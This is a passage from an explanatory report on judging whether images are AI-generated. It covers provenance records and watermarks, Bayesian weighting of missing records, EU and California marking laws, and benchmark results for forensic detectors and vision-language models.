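If publicly accusing an innocent photographer of fakery is 99 times as bad as missing a fake, an accusation requires a probability of fakery above 99 per cent. If an unnecessary human review is a tenth as bad as a missed fake, a probability above about 9 per cent justifies a review. The detector flag with even odds therefore justifies a review but not an accusation.

Jia and colleagues also argue, without the algebra, that more serious actions need stronger evidence. A sensitive signal can be enough to decide what reviewers inspect first. Limiting a picture's reach or its owner's income requires better calibration and review. Publicly naming someone as responsible requires the strongest corroboration, because a mistake does serious harm and is hard to undo. Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva propose default thresholds for military commanders, which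 others can adjust. A commander should have a 70 per cent probability that the material is authentic before a reversible response without physical force, 85 per cent before using force in an uninhabited area, and 95 per cent before using it in a populated one. The ordering of these thresholds is more convincing than their exact values.

Fixed cut-offs on the likelihood ratio itself are harder to defend, because they ignore both the prior and the stakes. A ratio of 10 raises a prior probability of 50 per cent to 91 per cent, but raises a prior of 1 per cent to only 9 per cent. Fixed cut-offs are also common in DNA database searches. *A Fast-Fourier-Transform-Based Dynamic Likelihood Ratio Framework for Controlling False Positives* reports that laboratories often set them at 1,000, 10,000 or 1,000,000, that people in the field frequently describe these figures as arbitrary, and that high cut-offs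 waste useful evidence. It proposes setting the threshold according to the risk in the case.

A model can use the range and the threshold together to decide when to abstain. If the whole range lies above or below the threshold, a better estimate would not change the decision. If the threshold falls inside the range, the model should withhold a verdict and say which fact would help. Often that fact lies outside the file. In an example from Wu and colleagues, an accounts department that receives a screenshot of a payment should check the transaction records before acting on the picture. For the bridge, the equivalent is a call to the road authority, whose answer would probably have a far larger likelihood ratio than anything a tool could extract from the pixels.

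## Field counts of provenance records and what a missing one means

If the photograph of the collapsed bridge has no provenance record, whether a model should take that as a warning depends on how often genuine photographs have one. On news websites, almost none do.

### Records on news websites

Each month, IPTC's Metawatch crawler downloads images from a curated list of news publishers and checks them for metadata. The run of 1 November 2026 covered 7,350 images from 477 publishers, and about 40 of the images (0.54 per cent) carried a signed record (IPTC, *Metawatch*, 2026). The share was 0.09 per cent in a May run and 0.22 per cent, or 15 of 6,845 images, in the July run. It seems to be growing, although the early runs covered fewer publishers and a few sites can shift numbers this small.

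The sample favours prominent pictures. According to IPTC's *About Metawatch* (2026), the crawler takes up to 20 articles per publisher from the previous 30 days and downloads only the lead image from each. Lead images are the most likely to come from an agency with their credits intact, so the share across all news pictures may be lower still. The crawler also downloads only the file that the website serves, which usually doesn't show whether the publisher removed a record or never had one.

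IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026) lists no camera maker among the signers of the 15 records from July, so the 0.22 per cent figure is not a count of camera records. OpenAI signed six, IPTC itself four, Adobe three and the design company Canva two. The crawler does not yet examine the individual statements inside each record, so it would miss any earlier camera record included in an Adobe one.

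The average also hides large differences between publishers, which are easier to see in the unsigned IPTC fields because more pictures have them. In November, 377 of the 477 publishers had none on any sampled image, while the German newspaper *taz* had them on all 20 of its images. Publishers' use of these fields also changes over time. The company IMATAG found credit metadata on 40 per cent of *Huffington Post UK* images in 2019, and IPTC found it on none in 2026. For *USA Today*, the figure went from zero to 95 per cent. IMATAG sampled every image above a certain width, not just lead images. That difference in sampling could exaggerate a rise but couldn't produce a fall to zero.

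Signed records pass through much of the same publishing software as these fields, so a model needs the rate for the specific publisher to interpret a missing record. The worldwide average could be badly wrong for a newsroom that keeps everything.

### Cameras, phones and generators

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) names Leica's M11-P, released in October 2023, as the first consumer camera to sign images at capture. An original 2016 photograph of a bridge collapse has no capture record because no camera on sale at the time could make one.

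Support has since spread. Google's Pixel phones can sign images, and in 2025 Sony released a camcorder that the Japanese column *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報* (小寺, 2026) describes as the first with C2PA. Sony later extended video signing to some of its mirrorless and cinema cameras. Broadcasters now receive more signed photographs, but they have trouble keeping the records through production. Adobe Premiere supports the records, but most other editing programs, including specialist ones for news, do not.

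A few organisations routinely sign their content. France Télévisions has signed its midday and evening news bulletins every day since September 2025, IPTC reports, and viewers can find the signed files on a special page of its website. A missing record would be odd on a file from that page, but normal on a clip of the same bulletin that somebody recorded from a television.

Image generators are further ahead than cameras, at least among the large companies. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2026) reports that by summer 2026, OpenAI was adding Google's SynthID watermark to its images and Meta was adding its own watermark, Content Seal. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, uses both signed records and invisible watermarks. But each company's public checker covers only that company's tools, and pictures made before a company began marking remain unmarked.

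Many AI companies still offer the public no way to check whether their generators made a file. For Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*, the news outlet Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS examined thirteen companies in August 2026, most of them makers of image, video or audio generators. Seven appeared to have no dedicated public detection tool. Among the other six, only one tool recognised every test image from its own company's generator. The survey counted detectors, so some of the seven may still mark their output in a way that outside checkers cannot read.

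### What platforms keep and what they label

Most pictures that reach a model have passed through social media, which removes most provenance records. For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it had a signed record, and posted it on eight large platforms with default settings. All eight removed the record. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was altered or synthetic, and viewers had to open the description to see this.

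Tests of labelling measure something different from counts of provenance records, because a platform can read a record, show a label and then discard the record. For Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, a reporter posted more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI in March 2026. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67 per cent, YouTube about half, TikTok about a third, and Instagram 15 of 105. In Indicator's first audit, in October 2025, the same five platforms labelled 169 of 516 posts.

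The gaps were partly due to the generators. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* (2026) notes that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI's models. Meta's AI tool relied on an unsigned IPTC field instead of a signed record. Instagram recognised some of the tool's images, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not.

A label of this kind is part of the web page, so it is lost when someone saves the picture and uploads it to a model. A model that can browse should therefore ask for a link to the post. The platform may have had access to a provenance record that the model does not, although at these detection rates the absence of a label proves little.

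How someone saves a video can affect whether it keeps its provenance record. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* reports a quick test in which the download button on Sora's website kept the record, while right-clicking and choosing "Save as" saved the same video without it. The person saving the video might not know that the two methods differ.

### How a record comes to be missing

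"No valid record" covers several histories, and they deserve different responses:

| What happened | A common innocent cause | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| No tool ever issued a record | An older camera, or signing switched off | The date, the device, or other pictures from the same source |
| Ordinary handling lost it | A platform upload, a screenshot or "Save as" | An earlier copy, or a watermark that leads to a stored record |
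| Somebody removed it on purpose | A photographer protecting a source | Usually nothing in the file |
| The file has a record that fails validation | Compression after signing, or an expired certificate | The validator's error message |

The last of these, the only one software can recognise from the file alone, accounted for two of the 15 records in the July crawl. One picture had changed since signing, which IPTC says typically happens when a content delivery network (a service that stores and serves copies of a website's files) recompresses it. The other record's certificate had expired. A model that treated every failed record as an attempted forgery would probably have mistaken two publishers' routine maintenance for fraud.

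Revocation needs more care because the model needs to know when and why an authority withdrew a certificate, and the label "invalid" doesn't include either. If somebody stole the signing key, a record made after the theft could come from the thief, but a record with a trusted time-stamp from well before the theft may still be good.

If a picture's watermark leads to a stored record, the picture once carried a record or derives from a picture that did. The watermark doesn't show who removed the record, but a platform is usually a better guess than a forger, since all eight platforms in the *Post*'s test removed records automatically.

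### How far a missing camera record should move the odds

Let $c$ be the share of genuine photographs that reach the checker with a valid camera record, and $f$ the share of fakes that do. By Bayes' rule, a missing record multiplies the odds that the picture is fake by

$$\frac{P(\text{no record}\mid\text{fake})}{P(\text{no record}\mid\text{genuine})}=\frac{1-f}{1-c}$$

If no fake carries a valid camera record, the multiplier is $1/(1-c)$. With $c$ at 0.22 per cent, it is 1.002, and a model that began at 50 per cent should move to 50.06 per cent. The November figure of 0.54 per cent would move it to 50.14 per cent. Both results overstate the shift, because the crawl counted records from any signer, not just cameras.

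A missing record has such a small effect because so few pictures have one. The probability the model assigns to "genuine" before looking for a record must equal the average of the probabilities it would assign after finding one and after not finding one, weighted by how likely each outcome is. In a batch that is half genuine, with $c$ at 0.22 per cent, about one picture in 900 has a record. Finding it raises the probability of "genuine" from 50 to 100 per cent. To keep the average at 50 per cent, the probability for each of the other 899 pictures must fall by a few hundredths of a percentage point.

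The result changes if the picture supposedly comes from someone who nearly always signs. It helps to split $c$ into two parts:

$$c=s\times k$$

where $s$ is the share of its pictures that the source signs and $k$ is the share of records that survive the route to the checker, which Jia and colleagues call durability. The examples below assume that no fake carries a valid record. All the source and route figures are invented except those in the first row.

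| Source and route | $c$ | Multiplier on the odds of "fake" | Probability of "fake", starting from 50% | Starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News images, July 2026 crawl | 0.22% | 1.002 | 50.1% | 1.0% |
| Source signs 95%, route keeps no records | 0% | 1 | 50% | 1.0% |
| Source signs 95%, route keeps half | 47.5% | 1.9 | 66% | 1.9% |
| Source signs 95%, route keeps 90% | 85.5% | 6.9 | 87% | 6.5% |
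| Source signs 95%, route keeps all | 95% | 20 | 95% | 17% |

How much a missing record matters therefore depends on how the picture arrived. If it supposedly came straight from the archive of an agency that signs 95 per cent of its work, a missing record is strong evidence against it. If it came through a messaging app that discards records, the agency's signing rate is irrelevant.

When $c$ is high, small errors in it change the multiplier a lot. The multiplier is 10 when $c$ is 90 per cent, 20 at 95 per cent and 100 at 99 per cent. If a checker looks at 20 pictures from an agency and finds a record on every one, the agency may still sign only 86 per cent of its pictures. An agency with that rate would produce 20 signed pictures in a row about one time in twenty, and its multiplier is only about 7. The checker therefore can't conclude that the agency always signs or that any unsigned picture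 must be fake.

Forged records, by contrast, have little effect on how much weight a missing record deserves. If 1 per cent of fakes carried a valid record from the agency, the multiplier would fall from 20 to 19.8, so a checker can be unsure how common forgery is and still know roughly how to weigh a missing record. Finding a record, however, would become much weaker evidence of authenticity.

### When an AI watermark is missing

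A missing AI mark lowers the odds that an image is synthetic. Let $w$ be the share of synthetic images in which the checker's decoder would find a mark. If the decoder almost never reports a mark that isn't there, a negative reading multiplies those odds by $1-w$. With $w$ at 40 per cent, the multiplier is 0.6, so a model that started with a 50 per cent probability that the image is synthetic should lower it to 37.5 per cent. That shift is useful but far too small to justify calling the image real.

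A checker can find a mark only if the generator added one, the mark survived, and the checker has a decoder that reads it. If generators mark 80 per cent of synthetic images, 90 per cent of the marks survive, and the checker's decoders can read half of those, $w$ is only 36 per cent. EBU reports practical failures in the survival of marks. SynthID's detector missed a Google-generated image when somebody photographed it on a screen, and Reuters found in July 2026 that Meta's tool failed to identify some of Meta's own images after cropping.

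A negative reading is much stronger evidence about one company's tools than about AI in general. Suppose Google's decoder recognises 95 per cent of the pictures that Google's tools made, and those tools made 10 per cent of the synthetic pictures in dispute. A negative reading then cuts the odds that Google's tools made this picture to about a twentieth of their previous value, but it cuts the odds that any AI made it by less than 10 per cent. A model should report "no sign of Google's watermark" rather than "not AI-generated".

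$w$ is even lower for deceptive images. Someone who wants to pass off a generated image of a bridge collapse as news can choose a generator that adds no mark, or try to remove the mark. If 5 per cent of deceptive images carry a readable mark, not finding one multiplies the odds that an image is synthetic by 0.95, which lowers a 50 per cent probability to 48.7 per cent. A model should use 5 per cent for $w$ when someone has a motive to deceive, even if 40 per cent is correct for synthetic images overall.

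What about a picture with neither a camera record nor an AI mark? If synthetic images never carry valid camera records and genuine photographs never carry AI marks, the combined multiplier on the odds of "synthetic" is

$$\frac{1-w}{1-c}$$

With $w$ at 40 per cent and $c$ at 0.22 per cent, the multiplier is about 0.6. It stays below 1 whenever AI marks are more common among synthetic images than camera records are among genuine ones. That is probably true of pictures on the open web today, so a file with no signals is, if anything, very slightly more likely to be a photograph than before anyone checked. For the agency that signs 95 per cent of its work and sends it over a route that keeps records, with $w$ at 5 per cent, the multiplier is 19, so a file with no signals is highly suspicious.

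### The economic argument that silence is suspicious

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each developed a well-known argument for treating silence as bad news. If sellers know the quality of their goods and can prove it for free, a buyer should ask why a seller stayed silent.

To apply the argument to pictures, suppose there are equal numbers of untouched photographs, retouched photographs and generated images, which an editor values at 100, 60 and 0. If no owner discloses which kind they have, the editor pays the average, about 53. Owners of untouched photographs can get more by proving what they have, so they do. The remaining pictures are an even mix of retouched and generated, worth 30 on average. Owners of retouched photographs therefore disclose too, to get 60 instead of 30. Only the owners of generated images still disclose nothing, so the editor can infer that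 any picture without a disclosure is generated.

Every step requires the owner to have proof, to lose nothing by showing it, and to know that the editor will see it. The editor must also know that these conditions hold. Most owners have no proof because their cameras never signed the files. Showing proof may reveal a name or location, and platforms discard it before the picture reaches the editor. The uploader is often not the photographer and may never have had the original file. The process therefore fails at the first step, because the editor can't treat pictures without proof as fakes when nearly all genuine photographs lack it too.

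A missing provenance record can be informative in a closed system. Suppose an insurer gives customers an app that signs each picture at capture and sends it straight to the claims department without recompressing it. If a customer emails an unsigned picture instead, the insurer has reason to ask why, although a broken phone would be a good explanation. A missing record could be similarly informative to news agencies that issue signing cameras to their staff and receive the files directly.

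*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a signed record as evidence when present and "silent when absent". That is a good rule for a picture from an unknown phone, but it would ignore useful information in the insurer's case. Everyone involved there could have signed, so a missing record is also evidence.

### People who cannot or dare not sign

Some people have good reasons to avoid a signed record. *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (Masnick, August 2026) quotes a WITNESS privacy report that describes a hypothetical documentary filmmaker. She enters her name and email address when she installs an editing program. By default, the program attaches her account details to every file she exports, and the setting to turn this off is in an advanced panel she has never opened. She films managers confronting workers who are trying to organise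 and sends the clip to a press freedom group, intending to stay anonymous, but the file includes her name.

WITNESS considers journalists, human rights defenders and documentary filmmakers the most exposed. Removing their names would not always protect them, because someone could trace a photographer's movements by combining times, places and device identifiers from months of published pictures. A government could also require journalists to register their identity before their work can carry verified credentials. WITNESS generally supports transparency rules for AI but objects to the way current tools can expose the people who use them.

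If models distrusted unsigned pictures, the filmmaker would have to choose between staying anonymous and being believed. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* warns that missing C2PA metadata can itself reduce trust in a picture. Young and colleagues at Microsoft share part of this concern and ask the industry to keep people from discrediting genuine media that has no provenance, since secure signing will not always be possible.

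Much of the unfairness is also a statistical mistake. Suppose half the genuine photographs of an event come from agency staff and half from bystanders, and that 95 per cent of the agency photographs have records but only 0.2 per cent of the bystanders' do. A model that pools them will use $c=47.6$ per cent and nearly double the odds of "fake" for any picture without a record. For a bystander's picture, the correct multiplier is 1.002. The model would be judging someone with an old phone partly by how often agency photographs have records. Using a separate rate for each kind of source corrects this and makes the model more accurate.

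But a forger can pretend to be a bystander. If a missing record never counts against a picture, anyone whose record contains an awkward fact has a reason to remove the record. For example, a model could easily identify a generated picture whose record declares AI use, but without the record it has only its prior to go on.

The complaint is correct, but penalising every picture without a provenance record is a bad remedy. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 pictures are synthetic, and everyone with a synthetic picture has removed its record. At the July rate, 8,980 of the 9,000 genuine photographs would have no record either. A model that treated pictures without records as fake would correctly flag all 1,000 synthetic ones, but would also wrongly flag about nine times as many genuine photographs. A milder penalty would do less harm but would still fall mostly on honest people.

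A better response is for the model to make stripping provenance records less useful by looking for a surviving watermark, searching for earlier copies, or asking for the original file if the person can safely provide it. The model can give weight to a refusal if the person claims to work for an agency that always signs and delivers originals. If the person is an anonymous witness, it should seek corroboration elsewhere, because demanding a signed original could endanger them.

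### What EU and California law now requires

Both jurisdictions require AI companies to mark their output, and most of the relevant dates have passed. Under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, providers of systems that generate images, video, audio or text must make the output detectable through a machine-readable mark. *You Talkin' to Me?* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, explains that this rule has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems that came onto the market from that date. Older systems had until 2 December 2026. iMagazine's *AI Act od dziś z nowymi obowiązkami* (2026) reported that deadline in Poland on the day it arrived.

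Organisations that use AI to make deepfakes of real people, places or events must also disclose that they did so, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). That duty kept its original date. Content already in circulation before 2 August needs no mark, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), though the European Commission recommends adding one where technically feasible. The marking duty applies to AI systems and does not require ordinary cameras to sign their photographs.

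California's AI Transparency Act took effect on 2 August 2026. It first applied to companies whose generators had more than a million monthly users or visitors. They had to put a hidden mark in images, video and audio, offer the option of a visible one, and provide a free public detection tool, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). On 30 September the state amended the law through SB 1000, with immediate effect. The amendment removed the size threshold and the visible option but kept the hidden mark, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). The mark must identify the company, the system and the time of creation, directly or through a link, and must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove to the extent technically feasible.

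SB 1000 also generally bars the companies' verification tools from revealing personal information found in a picture unless the person it concerns consents. This addresses part of WITNESS's concern, but it does not stop someone from using a different tool to read a name in the file.

A 2025 amendment requires platforms, from January 2027, to tell users when provenance data reliably show that content came from AI or a camera, and to let them inspect the data, among other things. It also requires cameras and other capture devices, from 1 January 2028, to embed a hidden disclosure by default and give users control over it, according to the California State Assembly's *AB 2713*. The device requirement covers only devices that the manufacturer first produces for sale in the state from that date, so phones people already own are exempt.

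The AI rules should raise $w$. If checkers could eventually find a mark in 80 per cent of synthetic pictures, a negative reading would cut the odds of "synthetic" to a fifth of their previous value, a much larger cut than it gives today. The gain could be far smaller for deceptive pictures, because a forger can run a noncompliant generator at home. The new rules also don't help with pictures from before August 2026, so a model should consider when a picture was made before deciding what a missing mark means.

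The camera rule will take years to have an effect. If 20 per cent of photographs came from signing devices and half the records survived, $c$ would be 10 per cent and a missing record would multiply the odds of "fake" by only 1.11. With 80 per cent signed and 90 per cent surviving, the multiplier would be about 3.6. Platforms matter as much as cameras because $c$ is the product of the signing and survival rates, and a model can use a record only if it is still in the file that someone downloads and passes on. If a developer fixes the penalty for missing records in 2026, it will probably be wrong by 2030, so the model should use current rates for each source and route.

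## Benchmarks of forensic detectors and of models' visual judgment

Most pictures reach a checker without a signed record or a readable watermark, so the checker has only the pixels to judge. A model can inspect the pixels itself or use a forensic detector's score. Researchers have measured the error rates of both methods many times, and the same detector can look almost perfect in one test and useless in another.

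### What detectors look for

Some methods look for traces of a camera, such as the noise pattern that sensor flaws leave in every picture. *Advanced Synthetic Image Detection Using Hybrid Feature Extraction* (2026) notes that AI-generated pictures lack this pattern, so its absence is evidence against a claim that a camera took the picture. This evidence is weak, because resizing and heavy compression degrade the pattern in genuine photographs.

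JPEG compression also leaves traces, because it divides a picture into small blocks and rounds off the detail in each one. If somebody pastes a bus from one photograph into another, the bus and its surroundings may have gone through different amounts of rounding. Error level analysis software saves the picture again at a known quality and maps how much each area changes. An area that changes unusually deserves a closer look, though sharp edges in an untouched photograph can also stand out.

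Image generators leave traces of their own. Many start from a small grid of values and enlarge it in steps, which creates regular relationships between neighbouring pixels. When software splits the picture into frequencies, these regularities show up as peaks. The NPR detector examines the neighbouring pixels directly. In *Low, High, and Semantic-Level Vision-Language Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) note that frequency traces are fainter in pictures from recent diffusion models, which form an image by gradually removing noise, than in pictures from an earlier type of generator. Blurring also makes the traces harder to find.

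Other detectors test how easily a generator can reproduce the picture. DIRE, for example, rebuilds the picture with a diffusion model and measures the difference between the two versions. The difference should be smaller for an AI-generated picture than for a camera photograph. The method takes a lot of computing, and Yao and colleagues point out that it works less well when the picture came from a generator other than the one rebuilding it.

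Many of the strongest recent detectors use learned features. A large vision network, already trained on millions of pictures from the web, converts an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. A much smaller classifier then learns which embeddings belong to AI images. *Simplicity Prevails* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) trained such a classifier on images from a single generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4. Using embeddings from a recent network called DINOv3, the classifier averaged 94.0 per cent accuracy on four collections of pictures from social media and online forums. Ten of the eleven specialised detectors in the same test averaged between 52 and 64 per cent, where guessing would give 50.

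Zhou and colleagues suggest that recent networks recognise AI images well because the web pages they were trained on already contained many of them. Several of their analyses support this, but they present no fully controlled experiment. If they are right, a network's ability to recognise AI images will decline as new generators appear, and developers will have to replace the network, not just the classifier.

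### New generators and unfamiliar subjects

Detectors usually do best on generators they saw in training. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) tested detectors on 33 generators at a cut-off score of 0.5. B-Free, a detector released in 2025, was right 98.9 per cent of the time for Stable Diffusion 1.4, but only 72.1 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and 60.2 per cent for GPT-Image-1.5. None of the twelve detector versions compared exceeded 78 per cent on either OpenAI generator.

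A new subject can be as difficult for a detector as a new generator. Jia and colleagues compile results from FakeForm, a benchmark that tests the two separately. The detector SAFE was 88.4 per cent accurate on unfamiliar generators but only 58.6 per cent on unfamiliar subjects. Another detector, AIDE, scored 90.8 and 67.0 per cent. The best result on unfamiliar subjects was 77.7 per cent. A developer whose users ask about collapsed bridges therefore needs to test detectors on pictures of disasters, even if a detector has done well on pets and holiday scenes from the same generator.

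People also find such scenes harder to judge. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed 192 people a mix of real and AI images. They recognised 58 per cent of the AI images of everyday life, but only 40 per cent of those of subjects such as war, disasters and political events. Their accuracy on real photographs was about 80 per cent for both kinds of subject.

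### Reposting and re-photographing

The same study introduced RRDataset, a collection of 10,000 real and 10,000 AI images designed to reproduce what happens to pictures in circulation. Li and colleagues sent every image through messaging and social media services two to six times. They also made a re-digitised version of each image by scanning or photographing a print, or by photographing a screen or projection. They then tested 17 detectors and 10 vision-language models.

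The table converts the published accuracies of four detectors and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from the time of the study, into likelihood ratios. Each ratio measures how strongly a verdict of "fake" or "real" supports that conclusion.

| | "Fake": original | "Fake": reposted | "Fake": re-digitised | "Real": original | "Real": reposted | "Real": re-digitised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRCT | 21 | 19 | 17 | 15 | 13 | 2.7 |
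| DIRE | 51 | 42 | 1.3 | 9.6 | 10 | 1.0 |
| SAFE | 8.3 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 52 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| AIDE | 3.7 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 13 | 7.9 | 3.0 | 25 | 4.4 | 2.5 |

SAFE detected 98 per cent of the original AI images but fewer than 1 per cent of the reposted ones. Its "real" verdict was the strongest in the table for original images, but became worthless after reposting because SAFE labelled almost every image real. DIRE's performance dropped little after reposting, but it detected only 1.4 per cent of the re-digitised AI images. AIDE was the most consistent, but its verdicts were never strong evidence.

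The results for DRCT, the most accurate detector overall, are more encouraging. After re-digitisation it detected only 64 per cent of the AI images, down from 94 per cent, but it raised no more false alarms than before. A "fake" verdict from DRCT therefore kept most of its value as evidence, while a "real" verdict lost most of it. If someone uploads a photograph of a screen that shows the bridge, a model should still take a "fake" verdict from DRCT seriously but give little weight to a "real" one.

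GPT-4o misjudged both real and fake images more often when they were re-digitised. It called 23 per cent of re-digitised real images fake, up from 7 per cent. When Li and colleagues gave it examples and told it to ignore the effects of reposting and re-photographing, its accuracy on re-digitised images rose from 73.1 to 78.6 per cent.

These figures may overstate the detectors' accuracy, since all but one had some training on part of RRDataset. Newer detectors can fail in the same way. *SPECTRA-Net* (2026) reports that its detector caught 76.7 per cent of RRDataset's original AI images but 45.4 per cent of the re-digitised ones.

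Heavy training on damaged pictures helps detectors. For the competition described in *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild*, Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026) assembled 108,750 real images and 185,750 AI images from 42 generators. They applied one to five random distortions, such as blur or compression, to half the test images. The competition used 36 types of distortion in total. They scored each entry by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen AI image gets a higher "fake" score than a randomly chosen real one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

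The winning team, from Ant Group, scored 0.997 on clean images and 0.972 on distorted ones. The ninth-placed team scored 0.995 and 0.834, so a test on clean images alone would hardly have separated the two. The winners had trained on millions of images, including some from commercial generators such as GPT-Image and Nano Banana Pro. Their result is therefore better evidence of what broad, up-to-date training can achieve than of how well a detector can recognise images from unseen generators.

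Two detectors can both have an excellent AUC of 0.97 and still give verdicts that deserve different weight. Suppose the first scores 94 per cent of fakes higher than any genuine photograph and can't distinguish the other 6 per cent from genuine ones. With a high enough cut-off, it never raises a false alarm. The second scores 94 per cent of genuine photographs lower than any fake, but scores the other 6 per cent exactly as it scores fakes. Its "fake" verdict has a likelihood ratio of at most about 17, whatever the cut-off. To weigh either detector's verdict, a model needs the false-alarm rate at the cut-off in use, but the competition's ranking doesn't require a cut-off.

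### The file-format shortcut

Sometimes a detector scores well because it has learned something irrelevant. In many collections, the real images are mostly JPEG files and the AI images are mostly PNG files, which store a picture without discarding detail. A detector can then separate the two groups by looking for compression traces. After deployment, it might call a genuine photograph fake because someone took a screenshot of it and saved it as a PNG, or miss a fake saved as a JPEG.

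Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?*, devised a test for this problem. They took 150 real and 150 AI images from each of 24 collections and made four versions of every image: unprocessed, JPEG, WebP (another compressed format) and a simulated triple repost. Pairing each version of the real images with each version of the AI images gives 16 combinations. A detector that ignores format should do about equally well when the real and AI images swap versions. The average change in AUC after such a swap is the format gap.

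| Detector | Mean AUC, 16 pairings | Worst pairing | Format gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPR | 48.6% | 13.2% | 35.7 |
| UnivFD | 49.7% | 34.6% | 14.9 |
| GAPL | 77.6% | 45.7% | 26.4 |
| OmniAID v1 | 89.0% | 70.3% | 12.7 |
| CuRe | 91.9% | 91.1% | 0.6 |
| DINOv3 classifier | 92.1% | 88.6% | 3.0 |
| SaySee | 97.2% | 94.6% | 2.5 |

NPR fell to chance on average. In its worst pairing, it ranked the real image as more suspicious than the AI image about 87 per cent of the time. Format was only part of the problem. Without this processing, NPR still averaged only about 60 per cent on the 24 collections, and UnivFD, another older detector, averaged about 55 per cent. GAPL is a clearer warning, because it averaged 98.4 per cent on seven standard benchmarks but scored below chance in its worst pairing. CuRe's tiny gap shows that a detector can learn to ignore format almost completely.

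SaySee, the method Xu and colleagues propose, avoids training on AI images altogether. It starts with a network that places pictures and sentences in the same embedding space. From many pairs of descriptions such as "an AI-generated painting of an animal" and "a painting of an animal made by a human artist", it computes a direction $w$ that runs from "real" to "AI-generated". For a picture with embedding $z$, the score is

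$$s=\langle z,w\rangle-b(z)$$

The first term measures how far the picture lies along that direction. The second, $b(z)$, corrects for the picture's format, type and content. SaySee estimates this correction from real images alone.

The corrections matter because the network scores some types of real image as suspicious. Before any correction, real paintings, illustrations, 3D renders, screenshots and document pages scored between 0.8 and 3.6 standard deviations higher than real photographs. A detector that does well on photographs could therefore give a false alarm on a genuine screenshot or scanned page. SaySee reduced the largest shift, for 3D renders, from 3.6 to 1.4 standard deviations.

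SaySee can also rank images well but misclassify many of them because its cut-off is in the wrong place. On one collection of images from recent generators, its AUC was 87.5 per cent, but its accuracy at its fixed cut-off, averaged over real and AI images, was 58.8 per cent. Developers therefore need to recalibrate the cut-off for each kind of material, even if the detector still ranks images well.

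### Video

Besides traces in single frames, a video detector can look for an object whose shape changes implausibly as it moves, or for speech that doesn't match the lips. But benchmark results for video are no more stable than those for still images. Jia and colleagues compare several benchmarks, the largest of which, AIGVDBench, includes more than 440,000 videos, 31 generators and 33 detectors. The detector I3D had an AUC of 89.1 per cent on videos that a generator had made from a starting image, but only 61.2 per cent on videos from closed commercial generators. Another detector, TimeSformer, had AUCs of 75.5 and 86.5 per cent respectively. A buyer who relied on results for one kind of video could therefore choose the worse detector for the other.

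Training a model on more examples doesn't necessarily make it much better at detecting difficult fakes. On the difficult part of a benchmark called AEGIS, versions of the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL initially caught only 22 to 23 per cent of the synthetic videos. Further training raised one version's score from 0.43 to 0.82 on familiar material, but only from 0.52 to 0.55 on the difficult part. The score has a maximum of 1 and reflects both missed fakes and false alarms.

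### Nineteen models and 198 portraits

*Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed comparison of current models with people, but it covers a narrower task. The researchers took 70 photographs of faces from a public dataset and, in July 2025, had ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3 describe each photograph and recreate it from the description. They set aside four people's pictures as practice examples, which left 198 portraits, one real and two AI-generated for each of 66 people.

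In an earlier study, 1,667 adults aged 20 to 69 each judged 20 portraits from the same set, ten of them real. They were right 85 per cent of the time. People in their twenties averaged 88.5 per cent and people in their sixties 65.9 per cent.

Kim and colleagues gave 19 models nearly the same task. Each model saw four labelled practice pictures, then judged the portraits one at a time, answering "real" or "AI" with a confidence from 0 to 100 and a one-sentence reason. The score was balanced accuracy, which gives half the weight to real photographs and a quarter to images from each of the two generators. Two-thirds of the portraits are AI images, so this weighting keeps a model from gaining by always answering "AI".

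None of the 14 models tested in June 2026 clearly beat young adults, and the best scored 87.1 per cent. Among five newer models given the same test in July, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol scored 92.8 per cent and Anthropic's claude-fable-5 scored 88.6 per cent. Price and reputation predicted scores poorly. Anthropic's flagship claude-opus-4.8 scored 64.0 per cent, while its cheaper claude-sonnet-4.6 scored 86.7 per cent.

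Similar scores can hide opposite habits. Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell two classes apart from a tendency to favour one answer. Let $H$ be the share of AI images called AI and $F$ the share of real photographs called AI. Then

$$d'=z(H)-z(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H)+z(F)\right]$$

where $z$ converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. A higher $d'$ means better discrimination. A negative $c$ means a lean towards "AI", and a positive one a lean towards "real".

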